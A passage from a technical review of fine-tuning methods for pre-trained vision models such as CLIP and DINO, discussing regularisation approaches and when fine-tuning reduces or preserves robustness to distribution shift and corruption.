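*TRACER* (2026) reviews a wider range of methods. Some keep the weights close to their starting values, as L2-SP does. Others keep the fine-tuned model's outputs similar to the original's, or use text to guide fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) restricts changes in the image network to directions that correspond to recognisable features of the original model. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler functions, and reports higher accuracy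 than ordinary fine-tuning on both ImageNet and five shifted test sets. Neither those five sets nor Kumar and colleagues' ten contain added noise or blur, so it is less certain how well these remedies preserve robustness to corruption.

Fine-tuning does not always reduce robustness. The original DINO was pre-trained on ImageNet alone, and fine-tuning all its weights on the same images improved its results under simulated weather and changes of style. Unlike a web-trained model, it had learned nothing from other images that fine-tuning could erase. The strongest web-trained models may not need fine-tuning for ordinary photographs. DINOv3 reached its 88.4% on ImageNet with all its pre-trained weights frozen.
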